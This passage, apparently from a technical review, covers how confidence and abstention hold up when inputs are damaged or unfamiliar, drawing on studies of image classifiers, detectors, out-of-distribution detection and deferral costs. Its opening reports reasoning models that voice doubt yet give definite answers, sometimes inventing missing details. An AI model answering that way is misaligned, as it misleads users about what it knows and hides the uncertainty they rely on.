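Letting one of the models, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy, but abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for o1 were mixed. The written reasoning often expressed doubt, but the model still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing details. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain.

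A system prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without many more refusals of answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues consider this useful in practice but doubt that it fixes the underlying reasoning. It may still be enough when the goal is deferral.

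## Image classifiers under increasing corruption

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list and gives each label a probability. It reads no question and writes no text, so the picture is its only evidence, and researchers can damage the picture step by step and watch the probabilities. The study that set the pattern for this work is Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*

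### Eighty kinds of damage

Ovadia and colleagues asked whether a model that is well calibrated on familiar data stays calibrated when the data change. They trained networks on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and ImageNet (1,000 categories), then tested them on photographs corrupted in one of 16 ways, at one of five intensities. They also rotated and shifted handwritten digits from MNIST, gave a text classifier newsgroup topics it had not seen, and scrambled some of the values in an advertising dataset.

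The comparison covered several ways of getting a confidence score:

- The plain network's highest label probability.
- The same probability after temperature scaling, fitted on clean data.
- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with a random part of its units switched off and averages the results.
- A deep ensemble, which averages the probabilities from ten networks trained separately from different random starting points.
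- Stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each parameter and averages over draws from those ranges.
- Cheaper versions of dropout and variational inference that apply only to the network's last layer.

Accuracy and calibration worsened with every method as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on clean and mildly damaged photographs, but its ECE rose considerably at higher intensities. On the advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score under shift than no correction. In the low-light study seven years later, a correction fitted on clean photographs likewise raised the error on dark ones.

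Ensembles had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) at the higher corruption intensities on both image datasets, and did best on the text task. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit, although going up to 50 still helped. Size alone does not explain the result, because doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help under medium or strong corruption. The ensembles' calibration still got worse as corruption increased. On the advertising data, dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles when more than 60% of the values were random.

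The methods ranked quite differently on the handwritten digits. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but the best Brier score under strong shift. However, it was hard to get working on larger datasets such as ImageNet, so a method that does well on a small, easy dataset may be a poor choice elsewhere.

The study relied mainly on ECE, Brier scores and accuracy above a given confidence. These metrics are informative about the level of confidence, but unlike AUROC, they do not isolate how well confidence ranks predictions within one condition.

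### What an ensemble can and cannot correct

Averaging lowers confidence when the networks disagree. If $p_m(k \mid x)$ is the probability that network $m$ gives to label $k$, then

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(k \mid x) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_m(k \mid x)$$

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the average confidence of its members. They are equal only if all the networks share a top label. For example, if five networks all predict "cat" with 95% confidence, the ensemble's confidence is 0.95. If two of them instead predict "dog" with 95% confidence and give "cat" 2%, the ensemble's confidence drops to $(3 \times 0.95 + 2 \times 0.02)/5 \approx 0.58$.

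An ensemble therefore works to the extent that its members make different mistakes on damaged photographs. Like repeated sampling from one model, it cannot detect a confident mistake that every member makes. This could limit its use for vision-language models, because training several from scratch is very expensive, and copies fine-tuned from one language model would share most of what they have learned and may well make the same mistakes.

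Ensembles can be well calibrated without being the best choice for deferral. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) compared several methods for finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina. On clean images, an ensemble of five networks had the lowest ECE, 0.031, which agrees with the 2019 results. But the networks' disagreement detected errors with an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.881 for test-time augmentation, which runs a single network on flipped and rotated copies of the image. The single network was also more than four times as fast. Maganti did not report this comparison for corrupted images, so it doesn't show which method ranks errors better on them.

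### Retinal photographs: the ranking weakens but survives

Segmentation means labelling every pixel, here as vessel or background. The usual accuracy measure is the Dice score, which is twice the number of correctly marked vessel pixels divided by the sum of the pixels marked as vessel and the true vessel pixels. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Maganti damaged the test images at two levels and measured how well uncertainty separated wrongly labelled pixels from correctly labelled ones. The last column shows how much the error rate fell when a rule deferred the most uncertain pixels in each image and only the remaining pixels were counted.

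| Damage | Dice | AUROC of uncertainty | Error reduction from deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild noise and blur | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong noise and blur, resolution cut to a quarter | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

The ranking can remain partly informative even when accuracy collapses. The last AUROC is 0.655, above the 0.5 expected by chance, and deferral still removed some of the errors. One likely reason is that a damaged image does not lose all its evidence at once. Blur can erase a thin vessel and leave a thick one visible, so some pixels remain easier to classify than others, whereas a question about the dish in a black frame has no easier and harder parts to rank.

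Maganti describes the uncertainty as degrading more slowly than the segmentation, with a 14% fall in AUROC against a 75% fall in Dice. But AUROC's margin above 0.5, the value for a useless signal, fell from 0.265 to 0.155, a loss of 42%. Under mild damage, that margin fell 44% while Dice fell 32%, so the uncertainty degraded faster than the segmentation.

The remaining signal is also weak. Its AUROC of 0.655 is barely above the 0.62 that Qwen2-VL's internal confidence scored in severe low light. The test set has only 20 images, and the paper reports AUROCs for Monte Carlo dropout on clean images that range from 0.722 in one table to 0.838 in another, a difference as large as the entire drop under strong corruption.

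The Dice score also doesn't measure how many pixels were wrong. Vessels typically cover 10–15% of a retinal photograph. If they cover 12%, a network that finds a tenth of the vessel area with no false alarms scores about 0.18, with 11% of its pixels wrong. A network that marks every pixel as vessel scores 0.21, with 88% wrong.

The uncertainty estimates degraded much less on undamaged photographs from two other collections, taken with different equipment. Dice fell by about 6.5 points, but AUROC fell only from 0.850 to 0.846 on one collection and to 0.835 on the other. The change of camera and patients seems to have harmed the estimates much less than slight noise and blur did.

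### Object detectors that respond differently to the same pictures

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels them. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, tested three detectors on ordinary photographs and on pictures showing the same kinds of object in bad weather or as paintings, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. These changes of style and setting don't form a graded series, as blur or darkness can, but accuracy fell just as sharply.

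The table shows the results with Monte Carlo dropout for ordinary photographs and for tattoos. Mean average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it labels and places them, with 1 as a perfect score. The percentage increases in entropy are calculated from the published values.

| Detector | Precision, ordinary | Precision, tattoos | Entropy, ordinary | Entropy, tattoos | Rise in entropy |
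|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.270 | 0.064 | 0.796 | 1.569 | 97% |
| YOLOv8x | 0.499 | 0.156 | 0.00920 | 0.01121 | 22% |
| RT-DETRx | 0.449 | 0.137 | 0.0936 | 0.1247 | 33% |

All three detectors lost more than two-thirds of their precision, but only Faster R-CNN's entropy nearly doubled. Müller and colleagues conclude that the other two are overconfident on unfamiliar pictures.

Part of the contrast comes from how the entropy is calculated. Faster R-CNN's entropy covers a single distribution over all the labels. YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx give each label its own yes/no probability, and the software averages the 80 separate entropies. Most of those labels are irrelevant to the object in the box, so averaging dilutes any change. If the entropies are summed instead, the total rises from 0.74 to 0.90 bits for YOLOv8x and from 7.5 to 10.0 bits for RT-DETRx.

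The conclusion holds for YOLOv8x. If the whole rise in entropy came from one label, that label's probability would have fallen from about 0.90 to 0.84, which is tiny compared with the loss of precision. The conclusion is less certain for RT-DETRx because its rise of 2.5 bits is not small, although a sum of yes/no entropies still isn't comparable with Faster R-CNN's measure.

Faster R-CNN was also the least accurate and worst calibrated of the three on ordinary photographs, with an ECE of 0.213 compared with 0.060 for YOLOv8x and 0.088 for RT-DETRx. As in the 2019 study, calibration on familiar data was a poor predictor of how confidence would change on unfamiliar data.

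A rise in average entropy counts only toward the level test. Müller and colleagues did not report how well entropy ranked incorrect detections above correct ones under shift. The average also covers only the boxes a detector kept, so it leaves out objects the detector missed altogether. Even for Faster R-CNN, entropy did not track accuracy closely. It was lower on sketches than on handmade objects, even though precision was lower too.

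The two studies show that an uncertainty signal can survive a collapse in accuracy. The retinal network kept some of its ranking, and one detector's average uncertainty rose sharply on pictures where another's barely changed. Whether a signal survives must therefore depend partly on the model and on how its uncertainty is computed. Neither study tested a model that writes text.

### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

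Many image networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so the network is a patchwork of linear functions. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to prove that, under a very mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1.

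The proof follows an input $x$ as a factor $\alpha$ scales it up. Beyond some point, the scaled input stays within one linear piece of the patchwork, where the score for label $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$ for some fixed weights $v_k$ and constant $a_k$. The gap between the scores of labels $j$ and $k$ is then

$$f_j(\alpha x) - f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, (v_j - v_k) \cdot x + (a_j - a_k)$$

and it grows in proportion to $\alpha$, apart from the constant. With two labels, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. Scaling the input by five, with the constants left out, makes the gap 10 and the confidence 0.99995, although the input contains no new evidence. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because dividing a growing gap by a fixed number only delays the rise.

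The theorem is a poor explanation for high confidence on dark images. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not directly apply to images, since pixel values have a maximum. Darkening also scales an image down. In the simplified case without constants, multiplying the pixels by 0.15 would shrink a gap of 10 to 1.5 and lower the confidence to 0.82. In practice, software usually subtracts an average brightness first, so the network does not receive a black image as zeros. Vision-language models also contain attention and normalization steps that the theorem does not cover.

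To fix this, they added noise images to the training data and trained the network to give every label the same probability on them. A stronger version searched near each noise image for the variant on which the network was most confident, and trained on that instead. This version lowered confidence on unrelated photographs as well as on noise.

### Why outputs can drift to a constant

Confidence can also fall. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied eight datasets, including corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and a set of text reviews. They found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions generally moved towards a constant. That constant was close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input:

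$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $y_i$ are the training labels. For an ordinary classifier, $f^{*}$ corresponds to the share of each label in the training data, which is 10% each with ten equally common labels.

The explanation is that each layer responds mostly to patterns that were common in training. An unfamiliar input contains fewer of these patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mainly on constants that the network adds regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage in the later layers. When they set the features near the end of the network to zero, the output was close to $f^{*}$.

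This is consistent with the finding that calibration gets worse under corruption. If accuracy falls from 95% to 40% while confidence falls from 96% to 70%, the predictions have moved towards the constant, but the model has become badly overconfident.

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Blurring photographs moved one network's estimates of people's ages towards the constant, but impulse noise (scattered pixels with extreme values) moved them away from it. The noise made the network's features larger and raised its age estimates. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network responded to the rough texture as it would to wrinkles. Dark photographs are often noisy, so the kind of noise may matter as much as the darkness.

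The drift toward a constant prediction can be useful if that prediction leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible choice, which was 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, the average reward for naming any one label is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, so a network whose predictions drift to the average rewards abstains. Their network abstained more often as the images became noisier, while a standard classifier almost never did, because abstention was never the right answer in its training. They don't claim that this is the best way to decide when to abstain.

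### Could a text prior keep confidence high in the dark?

The drift towards a constant prediction lowers confidence only if that prediction has low confidence. A classifier trained on scans of which 90% are labelled "healthy" would drift towards 90% confidence in "healthy", even when a scan is unreadable.

A vision-language model's confidence can also come from its text prior, the answer it favours from the question and its general knowledge of language before it uses the picture. In severe low light, the signal from the image may shrink, as in Kang and colleagues' classifiers, and leave the text to determine the answer. If the text prior strongly favours one option, confidence would stay high as the photograph darkens, with the text replacing the picture as its source. This is the more plausible of the two explanations for near-constant confidence on dark photographs, but it is only a hypothesis,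 and Kang and colleagues did not test vision-language models.

There are reasons for doubt. In the low-light study, the wrong options were random, so a well-calibrated text prior would give each option about 25%. SmolVLM also did better than chance on the dark images, so the images must still have had some influence on its answers.

A simple first test would be to ask the same questions without an image and record the probability of each of the four options. If the highest probability averages about 25%, the text prior cannot be keeping confidence high.

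If it is much higher, the next step is to measure how close the model's answers on dark photographs are to its answers without one. For question $q_i$ and its photograph $v_i^{(s)}$ at severity $s$, this distance is

$$D(s) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\big( p(\cdot \mid q_i, v_i^{(s)}) \,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid q_i, \varnothing) \big)$$

where $\varnothing$ means no image and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Kang and colleagues used the same divergence to measure how close a classifier was to its constant.

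Suppose that a model given only the text assigns 85% probability to pizza and 5% to each of three other dishes, including ramen. When it also sees a clear photograph of ramen, it assigns 94% to ramen and 2% to each of the others, at a distance of 2.65 from its text-only prediction. When the photograph is darkened, it assigns 82% to pizza, 8% to ramen and 5% to each of the other two, and the distance is 0.008. The model's confidence in its top answer has fallen only from 94% to 82%, but that answer now comes almost entirely from the text.

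The hypothesis predicts that, as the photograph darkens, $D(s)$ approaches zero and the image-dependent part of the hidden states shrinks, while confidence stays high. Since a missing image may be unusual for the model, the experimenter should repeat the comparison using a dark photograph of a different dish, which should produce nearly the same answer if the hypothesis is right. If $D(s)$ and confidence both stay high, the model is still responding to the picture and probably misreading it, as the age estimator seems to have done with noise.

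## Checking the input instead of the answer

If a model's confidence stays high on dark photographs, an alternative is to check the photograph before asking the model. Ferdous recommended this after the first low-light study, and voice detectors similarly check audio for speech recognizers. Rejecting silence prevents errors because any text is a wrong transcript of it. But whether a photograph is unusual often doesn't predict whether the model will be wrong about it. Qwen2-VL was right on 99% of the photographs rotated by 20 degrees, while larger models made confident mistakes on POPE questions about undamaged pictures. A check for unusual inputs could reject the rotated photographs and pass the POPE ones.

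### What detectors of unusual inputs measure

Out-of-distribution detection scores how unusual each input is and flags those above a threshold. The usual AUROC for such a detector is the chance that it scores a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one, so a high value does not show that the detector finds the model's errors.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that popular detectors do not reliably find unusual inputs either, because they don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Some measure how far an input's features (the numbers in a classifier's last hidden layer) are from those of the training data, and others measure how unsure the classifier is about the label.

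In one experiment showing how features fail, a network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and was then given pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training had not rewarded the network for learning how cats differ from dogs.

Uncertainty about the label is an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. Classifiers are unsure about familiar photographs that show several objects, and detectors separated such photographs from new categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers can also label unfamiliar pictures confidently. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, uncertainty-based detectors accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

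Li and colleagues find the usual fixes inadequate. Training a classifier to be unsure on outliers lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects by over 10%. Adding an "anything else" category worked only when the test images resembled the outliers used in training. Ensembles measure uncertainty about the model's parameters, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though the model can still receive unfamiliar inputs.

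Much of this criticism matters less for deferral. A system deciding whether to answer needs to know whether its label is likely to be wrong, and label uncertainty is at least meant to measure that. A photograph with several objects may deserve deferral even if it is familiar. But the confident "cat" label for a dog is a problem for deferral too.

The claim that some of the detection error is irreducible also goes too far. Li and colleagues estimate this error by training a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar features, and even with their largest model, the classifier has an error of over 5%. But that limit applies only to linear classifiers on one layer. A nonlinear classifier, or one that uses earlier layers, might do better.

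A compromise is to check whether an image is typical of the label the model gave it. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that match images to captions. The method fits a Gaussian distribution to the image features of each category, using as few as ten pictures, and combines the result with the model's own confidence. This improved error detection on five datasets, including Food101. The method assumes that test images resemble the pictures used for fitting, and severely dark images would not.

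### Why a high likelihood is not reassuring

A low probability density under a generative model of images can serve as a warning that a picture is unfamiliar, but these models can also give unfamiliar pictures higher densities than familiar ones. A vision-language model gives probabilities for text, so this check needs a separate image model. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) showed that models trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures.

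The geometry of high-dimensional space makes this less strange. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose that a model describes them with a standard Gaussian distribution, centred on a flat grey picture. The log-density of a picture $x$ is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{3072}{2} \log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2} \|x\|^2$$

At the centre, $\|x\|^2 = 0$. For a typical sample, $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so it is about 3,072. The log-density is therefore about 1,536 higher at the centre than at a typical sample. Yet samples almost never fall near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume. Nearly all lie in a thin shell about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from the centre.

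Lowering the contrast moves a picture towards the centre. Halving every value of a typical sample reduces $\|x\|^2$ from 3,072 to 768, which raises the log-density by 1,152. By a standard bound, the chance that a random sample falls that close to the centre is below 1 in $10^{424}$. Yet a likelihood check would accept the faded picture and score it above a typical sample. Real photographs do not follow this Gaussian, but the calculation shows why a low-contrast picture can get a higher density than the training data.

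The density also depends on how software stores the picture. Suppose a copy of a picture is darkened by multiplying its pixel values by 0.15. Undoing the brightness curve of ordinary image files, by raising pixel values to the power 2.2, would increase the copy's log-density relative to the original's by $3072 \times 1.2 \times \log(1/0.15) \approx 7{,}000$, although neither picture would have changed.

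*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) attributed part of the problem to the design of one kind of model, the normalizing flow. Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect density model would not solve it, because the odds that an input is unfamiliar depend on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid x)}{P(\text{familiar} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{unfamiliar})}{P(\text{familiar})}$$

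A density model gives only $p(x \mid \text{familiar})$. In one example, familiar and unfamiliar data are single numbers drawn from Gaussians with variance 1, with mean 0 for familiar data and mean 2 for unfamiliar data. Flagging low density under the correct model gives an AUROC of 0.86 (calculated here), because it also flags familiar numbers far below zero. A badly wrong model whose mean is far below zero gives larger numbers lower density, so flagging low density under that model gives 0.92, the best possible AUROC.

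One proposed fix, from *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren et al., 2019), supplies the missing half of the ratio by dividing by the density from a second model meant to capture background statistics. Another is a typicality test, which flags unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. It would catch the faded picture above but miss a flat picture in which every value is 1, since $\|x\|^2$ is then exactly 3,072. Li and colleagues add that typicality has several definitions and that choosing among them can be arbitrary.

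### Detectors for damage

Cameras fail in a limited number of recurring ways, whereas unfamiliar objects vary endlessly. A detector for blur, noise or darkness can therefore be trained on examples of the failures it has to find, which avoids much of Li and colleagues' objection to outlier training.

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, add a small network that reads several layers of an object detector. They damage two different photographs in the same way and train the network to give them similar outputs, while pushing apart the outputs for different kinds of damage. The network thus learns to represent the damage and ignore the scene. They then average the outputs for clean photographs into a reference point $\mu$. The damage score for a new photograph with output $z$ is

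$$S(x) = 1 - z \cdot \mu$$

where $z$ and $\mu$ have length 1, so the score is zero if they point the same way. An engineer sets the alarm threshold on clean photographs to get an acceptable rate of false alarms. The detector itself keeps its original training, because it should give the same answer despite mild damage, while the monitor should react to it.

The table gives the AUROC for telling damaged from clean photographs on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The test used a different set of corruptions from the one used in training.

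| Score | Mildest damage | Middle severity | Strongest damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation monitor on YOLOv10-m | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Image-quality features (ARNIQA), distance from clean | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Activation histograms | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Detection confidence (RetinaNet) | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Normalizing flow on early-layer features | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The last row shows another fix for likelihood, which is to model a network's features instead of raw pixels. It was no better than chance at detecting mild damage. The degradation monitor's AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.97 on real bad weather in three driving datasets, and adding artificial weather to its training data consistently helped.

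The comparison with detection confidence is a little unfair, because confidence need not fall when mild damage leaves the detections correct. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not estimate correctness. A monitor that detects mild damage very well could even make deferral worse if its threshold rejects many photographs the detector handles well.

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, tries to link damage to failure more directly, for cameras in driver-assistance systems. A small network estimates the severity $s_i$, from 0 to 1, of twelve kinds of damage, including low light. The health score multiplies them together:

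$$H = \prod_{i=1}^{12} (1 - s_i)^{k_i}$$

The exponent $k_i$ is larger for more dangerous faults, so one serious fault can trigger a warning by itself. At a severity of 0.3, a blocked lens ($k = 1.84$) lowers health to 0.52, low light ($k = 1.30$) to 0.63 and file compression ($k = 0.76$) to 0.76.

Aher tested whether the health score fell below 0.8 before a separate object detector lost 20% of its accuracy. Seven kinds of damage caused that much loss, and the warning came first in all seven, by 0.47 severity units on average. The lead was 0.3 for low light and only 0.1 for motion blur. Without further training, the monitor detected real fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%.

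There are signs that the monitor warns early because it is oversensitive. It also warned about the other five kinds of damage, for which the detector never reached the failure mark. For compression, the lead was 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, so the warning must have come at a severity of 0.1 or less, where the formula gives a health of at least 0.92. Raising the warning threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 did not change the average lead, which we would expect if most warnings already came at the first step. The rate of false warnings on clean photographs would help to settle this, but Aher does not report it.

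The study also includes a case in which damage to the input did not cause a matching loss of accuracy. As defocus blur increased, health fell, but the detector's accuracy did not fall steadily, and the correlation between the two was −0.91.

### When the output is an image

Some generative models produce images that people treat as measurements, such as a medical scan reconstructed from only a few X-rays. There is no single answer to check, and the model may fill gaps with plausible details from its training data.

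Kim and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, propose reconstructing the same object from different subsets of its measurements and checking whether the results agree. They trained a model only on handwritten zeros, then used it to reconstruct all ten digits from simulated X-ray projections. They reconstructed each picture from ten random sets of measurements. The smallest sets had 11 projections of 22 values each, or 242 measurements for a 784-pixel picture. Reconstructions of zeros varied less than those of other digits, especially with few measurements, and the digits with more variation also had larger errors.

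This was a toy test with 100 pictures, and the method has two stated limitations. Extra noise can make a familiar picture look unfamiliar, and the method can't detect an oddity that doesn't affect the measurements. The second limitation resembles the black frame case, where a model's answers agree perfectly because it always gives the same one.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Distribution-to-Distribution Flow Matching for Scientific Imaging*, encountered another failure. Their models turn one image into another, for example a picture of untreated cells into a prediction of how cells look after a drug. Flow matching trains a network to make this change in small steps. For a model with parameters $\theta$ and output $x_1$, the variance of the output splits into two parts:

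$$\text{Var}(x_1) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\text{Var}(x_1 \mid \theta)\big] + \text{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[x_1 \mid \theta]\big)$$

The first part is aleatoric, the variation among images from one version of the network. The second is epistemic, the disagreement among versions, which Wu and colleagues create with Monte Carlo dropout. With only four independent images per version, the epistemic estimate would include a quarter of the aleatoric variance. They reduce this error by pairing each random disturbance with its negative, which cancels much of the noise.

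Wu and colleagues found that uncertainty could fall on unfamiliar inputs, where one would expect it to rise, because the models collapsed towards overconfident predictions. They therefore reversed the score, so that low uncertainty was the warning. With the reversed score, epistemic uncertainty detected unreliable images with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.89 in four tests. Aleatoric uncertainty reached 0.73 to 0.87 in three of them but only 0.309 in the fourth, which changed the brightness of cell images. Without the reversal, it would have scored 0.691 there.

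Whether high or low uncertainty should trigger the warning therefore depended on the dataset and the kind of uncertainty. Wu and colleagues recommend rechecking this in new settings, but that requires examples of known failures, which a deployed system often lacks.

### Comparing with a blank image

With a vision-language model, a user can check whether a photograph supported a particular answer, not just whether the photograph looks damaged. The user asks the same question with a black image in place of the photograph. If the answer and its confidence stay the same, the photograph did not support them. Repeating this across many photographs would test for a text prior.

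Small changes in confidence can be misleading near 100%, so it helps to compare odds. Suppose a model gives "pizza" 85% on a black image because the question suggests it, and 99% on a clear photograph of a pizza. The odds rise from 5.7 to 99, a factor of about 17, so the photograph added strong evidence even though confidence rose by only 14 points. If a dark photograph gives 82%, the odds fall slightly to 4.6, and nearly all the confidence comes from the question.

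This check requires a second run of the model but no labelled answers. If a commercial model doesn't provide token probabilities, one could compare its stated confidence instead, though this often varies too little to be useful. An unsupported answer may still be right, since many of the medical exam questions were answered correctly without their pictures. A large change between the two runs doesn't prove that the answer is correct either, because the model may be misreading the picture.

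Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, build the comparison into the training of a hidden-state probe, a method they call blind-image contrastive ranking. They record a model's hidden state just before it answers, once with the real image and once with a black one. The probe learns to predict from the real-image state whether the answer will be right. An extra penalty applies to each question the model answered correctly:

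$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - (c_{\text{real}} - c_{\text{black}})\big)$$

Here $c_{\text{real}}$ and $c_{\text{black}}$ are the probe's confidence with each image, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap that avoids a penalty. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, scores of 0.8 and 0.7 give a penalty of 0.1, while 0.8 and 0.5 give none. After training, the probe needs only the real image, so the check adds almost no computation.

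They trained the probe on 20,000 questions from one dataset and tested it on about 30,500 questions from that dataset and six others, with five open models. The table gives averages over the models, and AUROC here measures error detection.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Blind-image contrastive ranking | 0.786 | 0.071 |
| Ordinary hidden-state probe of the same design | 0.766 | 0.093 |
| Asking the model to rate its answer | 0.656 | 0.275 |

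The black images helped modestly. Removing the penalty lowered AUROC by 0.033, but the separately tuned ordinary probe scored only 0.021 below the probe with the penalty. Most of the advantage over asking the model comes simply from reading its hidden states, which users of closed commercial models cannot do.

Training with black images worked better than training with white images, noise, blurred copies or shuffled pixels. A dark photograph falls between the two kinds of image the probe was trained on, so an engineer would still have to test whether the probe's score falls gradually as photographs get darker. Khanmohammadi and colleagues cite earlier work in which hidden-state probes performed much worse on degraded images.

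### What a gate costs

A gate that rejects every dark photograph prevents all errors on them, but it also discards every right answer. In Ferdous's repeat, the compressed 7B model was right on 80 of 100 photographs in the darkest condition, so rejecting them all would avoid 20 errors and lose 80 right answers. The confidence threshold set on clean photographs also avoided all 20 errors, but kept 39 of the right answers.

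Let asking a person cost 1 and a wrong answer cost $L$. The table compares the total costs for the 100 photographs.

| Policy | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Passed to a person | Cost if $L = 4$ | Cost if $L = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 200 |
| Reject every dark photograph | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Confidence threshold | 39 | 0 | 61 | 61 | 61 |

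If an error is only four times as bad as asking a person, the gate is worse than no protection. The threshold has the lowest loss in both columns, but it gave only 39 answers, and finding no errors among them is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7.4%. At that rate, about 2.9 of the 39 answers would be wrong, and the gate would have a lower loss than the threshold once $L$ exceeded 13.5. Rejecting every dark photograph can therefore be reasonable when errors are very serious, until larger tests are available.

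As with a deferral threshold, rejecting a whole condition is better than answering everything only if the model's accuracy there is below $1 - 1/L$. A light meter cannot measure that accuracy. At the same nominal darkness, the 2B model's accuracy was 22% in one run and 60% in the next. At 22% accuracy, a gate loses 22 right answers and avoids 78 errors per 100 inputs, which is worthwhile for any $L$ above about 1.3.

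How much a gate hurts performance also depends heavily on its threshold. Zhang (2026) measured this for a 3-billion-parameter model in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, using questions whose image or answer options sometimes did not fit. A probe computes a score from the model's scores for its first token, and software replaces the answer with "none of the above" when the probe's score is below the threshold. The test had 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones.

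| Threshold | Unanswerable questions declined | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 54.63% | 0 |
| Set to lose no right answers in calibration | 61.94% | 0 |
| Set to lose at most 0.5% in calibration | 74.05% | 8 |
| Probe's default | 92.16% | 298 |

Moving from the second row to the third meant declining about 612 more unanswerable questions and losing 8 right answers, or about 76 questions declined for each right answer lost. Moving from there to the default meant declining another 915 but losing 290 more right answers, or only about 3 for each. The same method would suit dark photographs, although these questions were not about them. An engineer who has labelled photographs can count the right answers that each threshold discards before choosing one.

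Rejection also costs less when the system can ask for another photograph instead of a person's help. Becker and colleagues suggest that an alarm could prompt the system to take another picture. Suppose that asking a person costs 1, asking for a second photograph costs 0.1, and the user can turn on a light. A hundred retakes cost 10. If the model then does as well as it did on Ferdous's clean photographs, it passes 10 of them to a person and gets the other 90 right, for a total cost of 20. Brightening the dark picture with software would spare the user a retake, but it lowered accuracy on moderately dark, noisy frames in Park and colleagues' test.

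## What can be guaranteed when inputs change

Deferral thresholds, hidden-state probes and image gates all depend on labelled examples collected before deployment. A short proof shows that no method can guarantee that confidence scores will still match accuracy after every possible change in the photographs.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a model receives 100 dark photographs from a restaurant, each showing a faint round shape, and answers "pizza" every time. In world A, 90 of the dishes are pizzas and 10 are quiches. In world B, those 90 are quiches and the other 10 are pizzas. The pixels, the model and all the labelled data are the same in both worlds.

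1. Software computes the confidence scores from the model, the labelled data and the new photographs.
2. These are the same in both worlds, so the average confidence $\bar{c}$ is the same too.
3. The model is right 90% of the time in world A and 10% of the time in world B, so a calibrated $\bar{c}$ would have to be 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other.
4. Whatever the value of $\bar{c}$,

$$|\bar{c} - 0.9| + |\bar{c} - 0.1| \geq 0.8$$

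so average confidence is wrong by at least 40 percentage points in one of the worlds.

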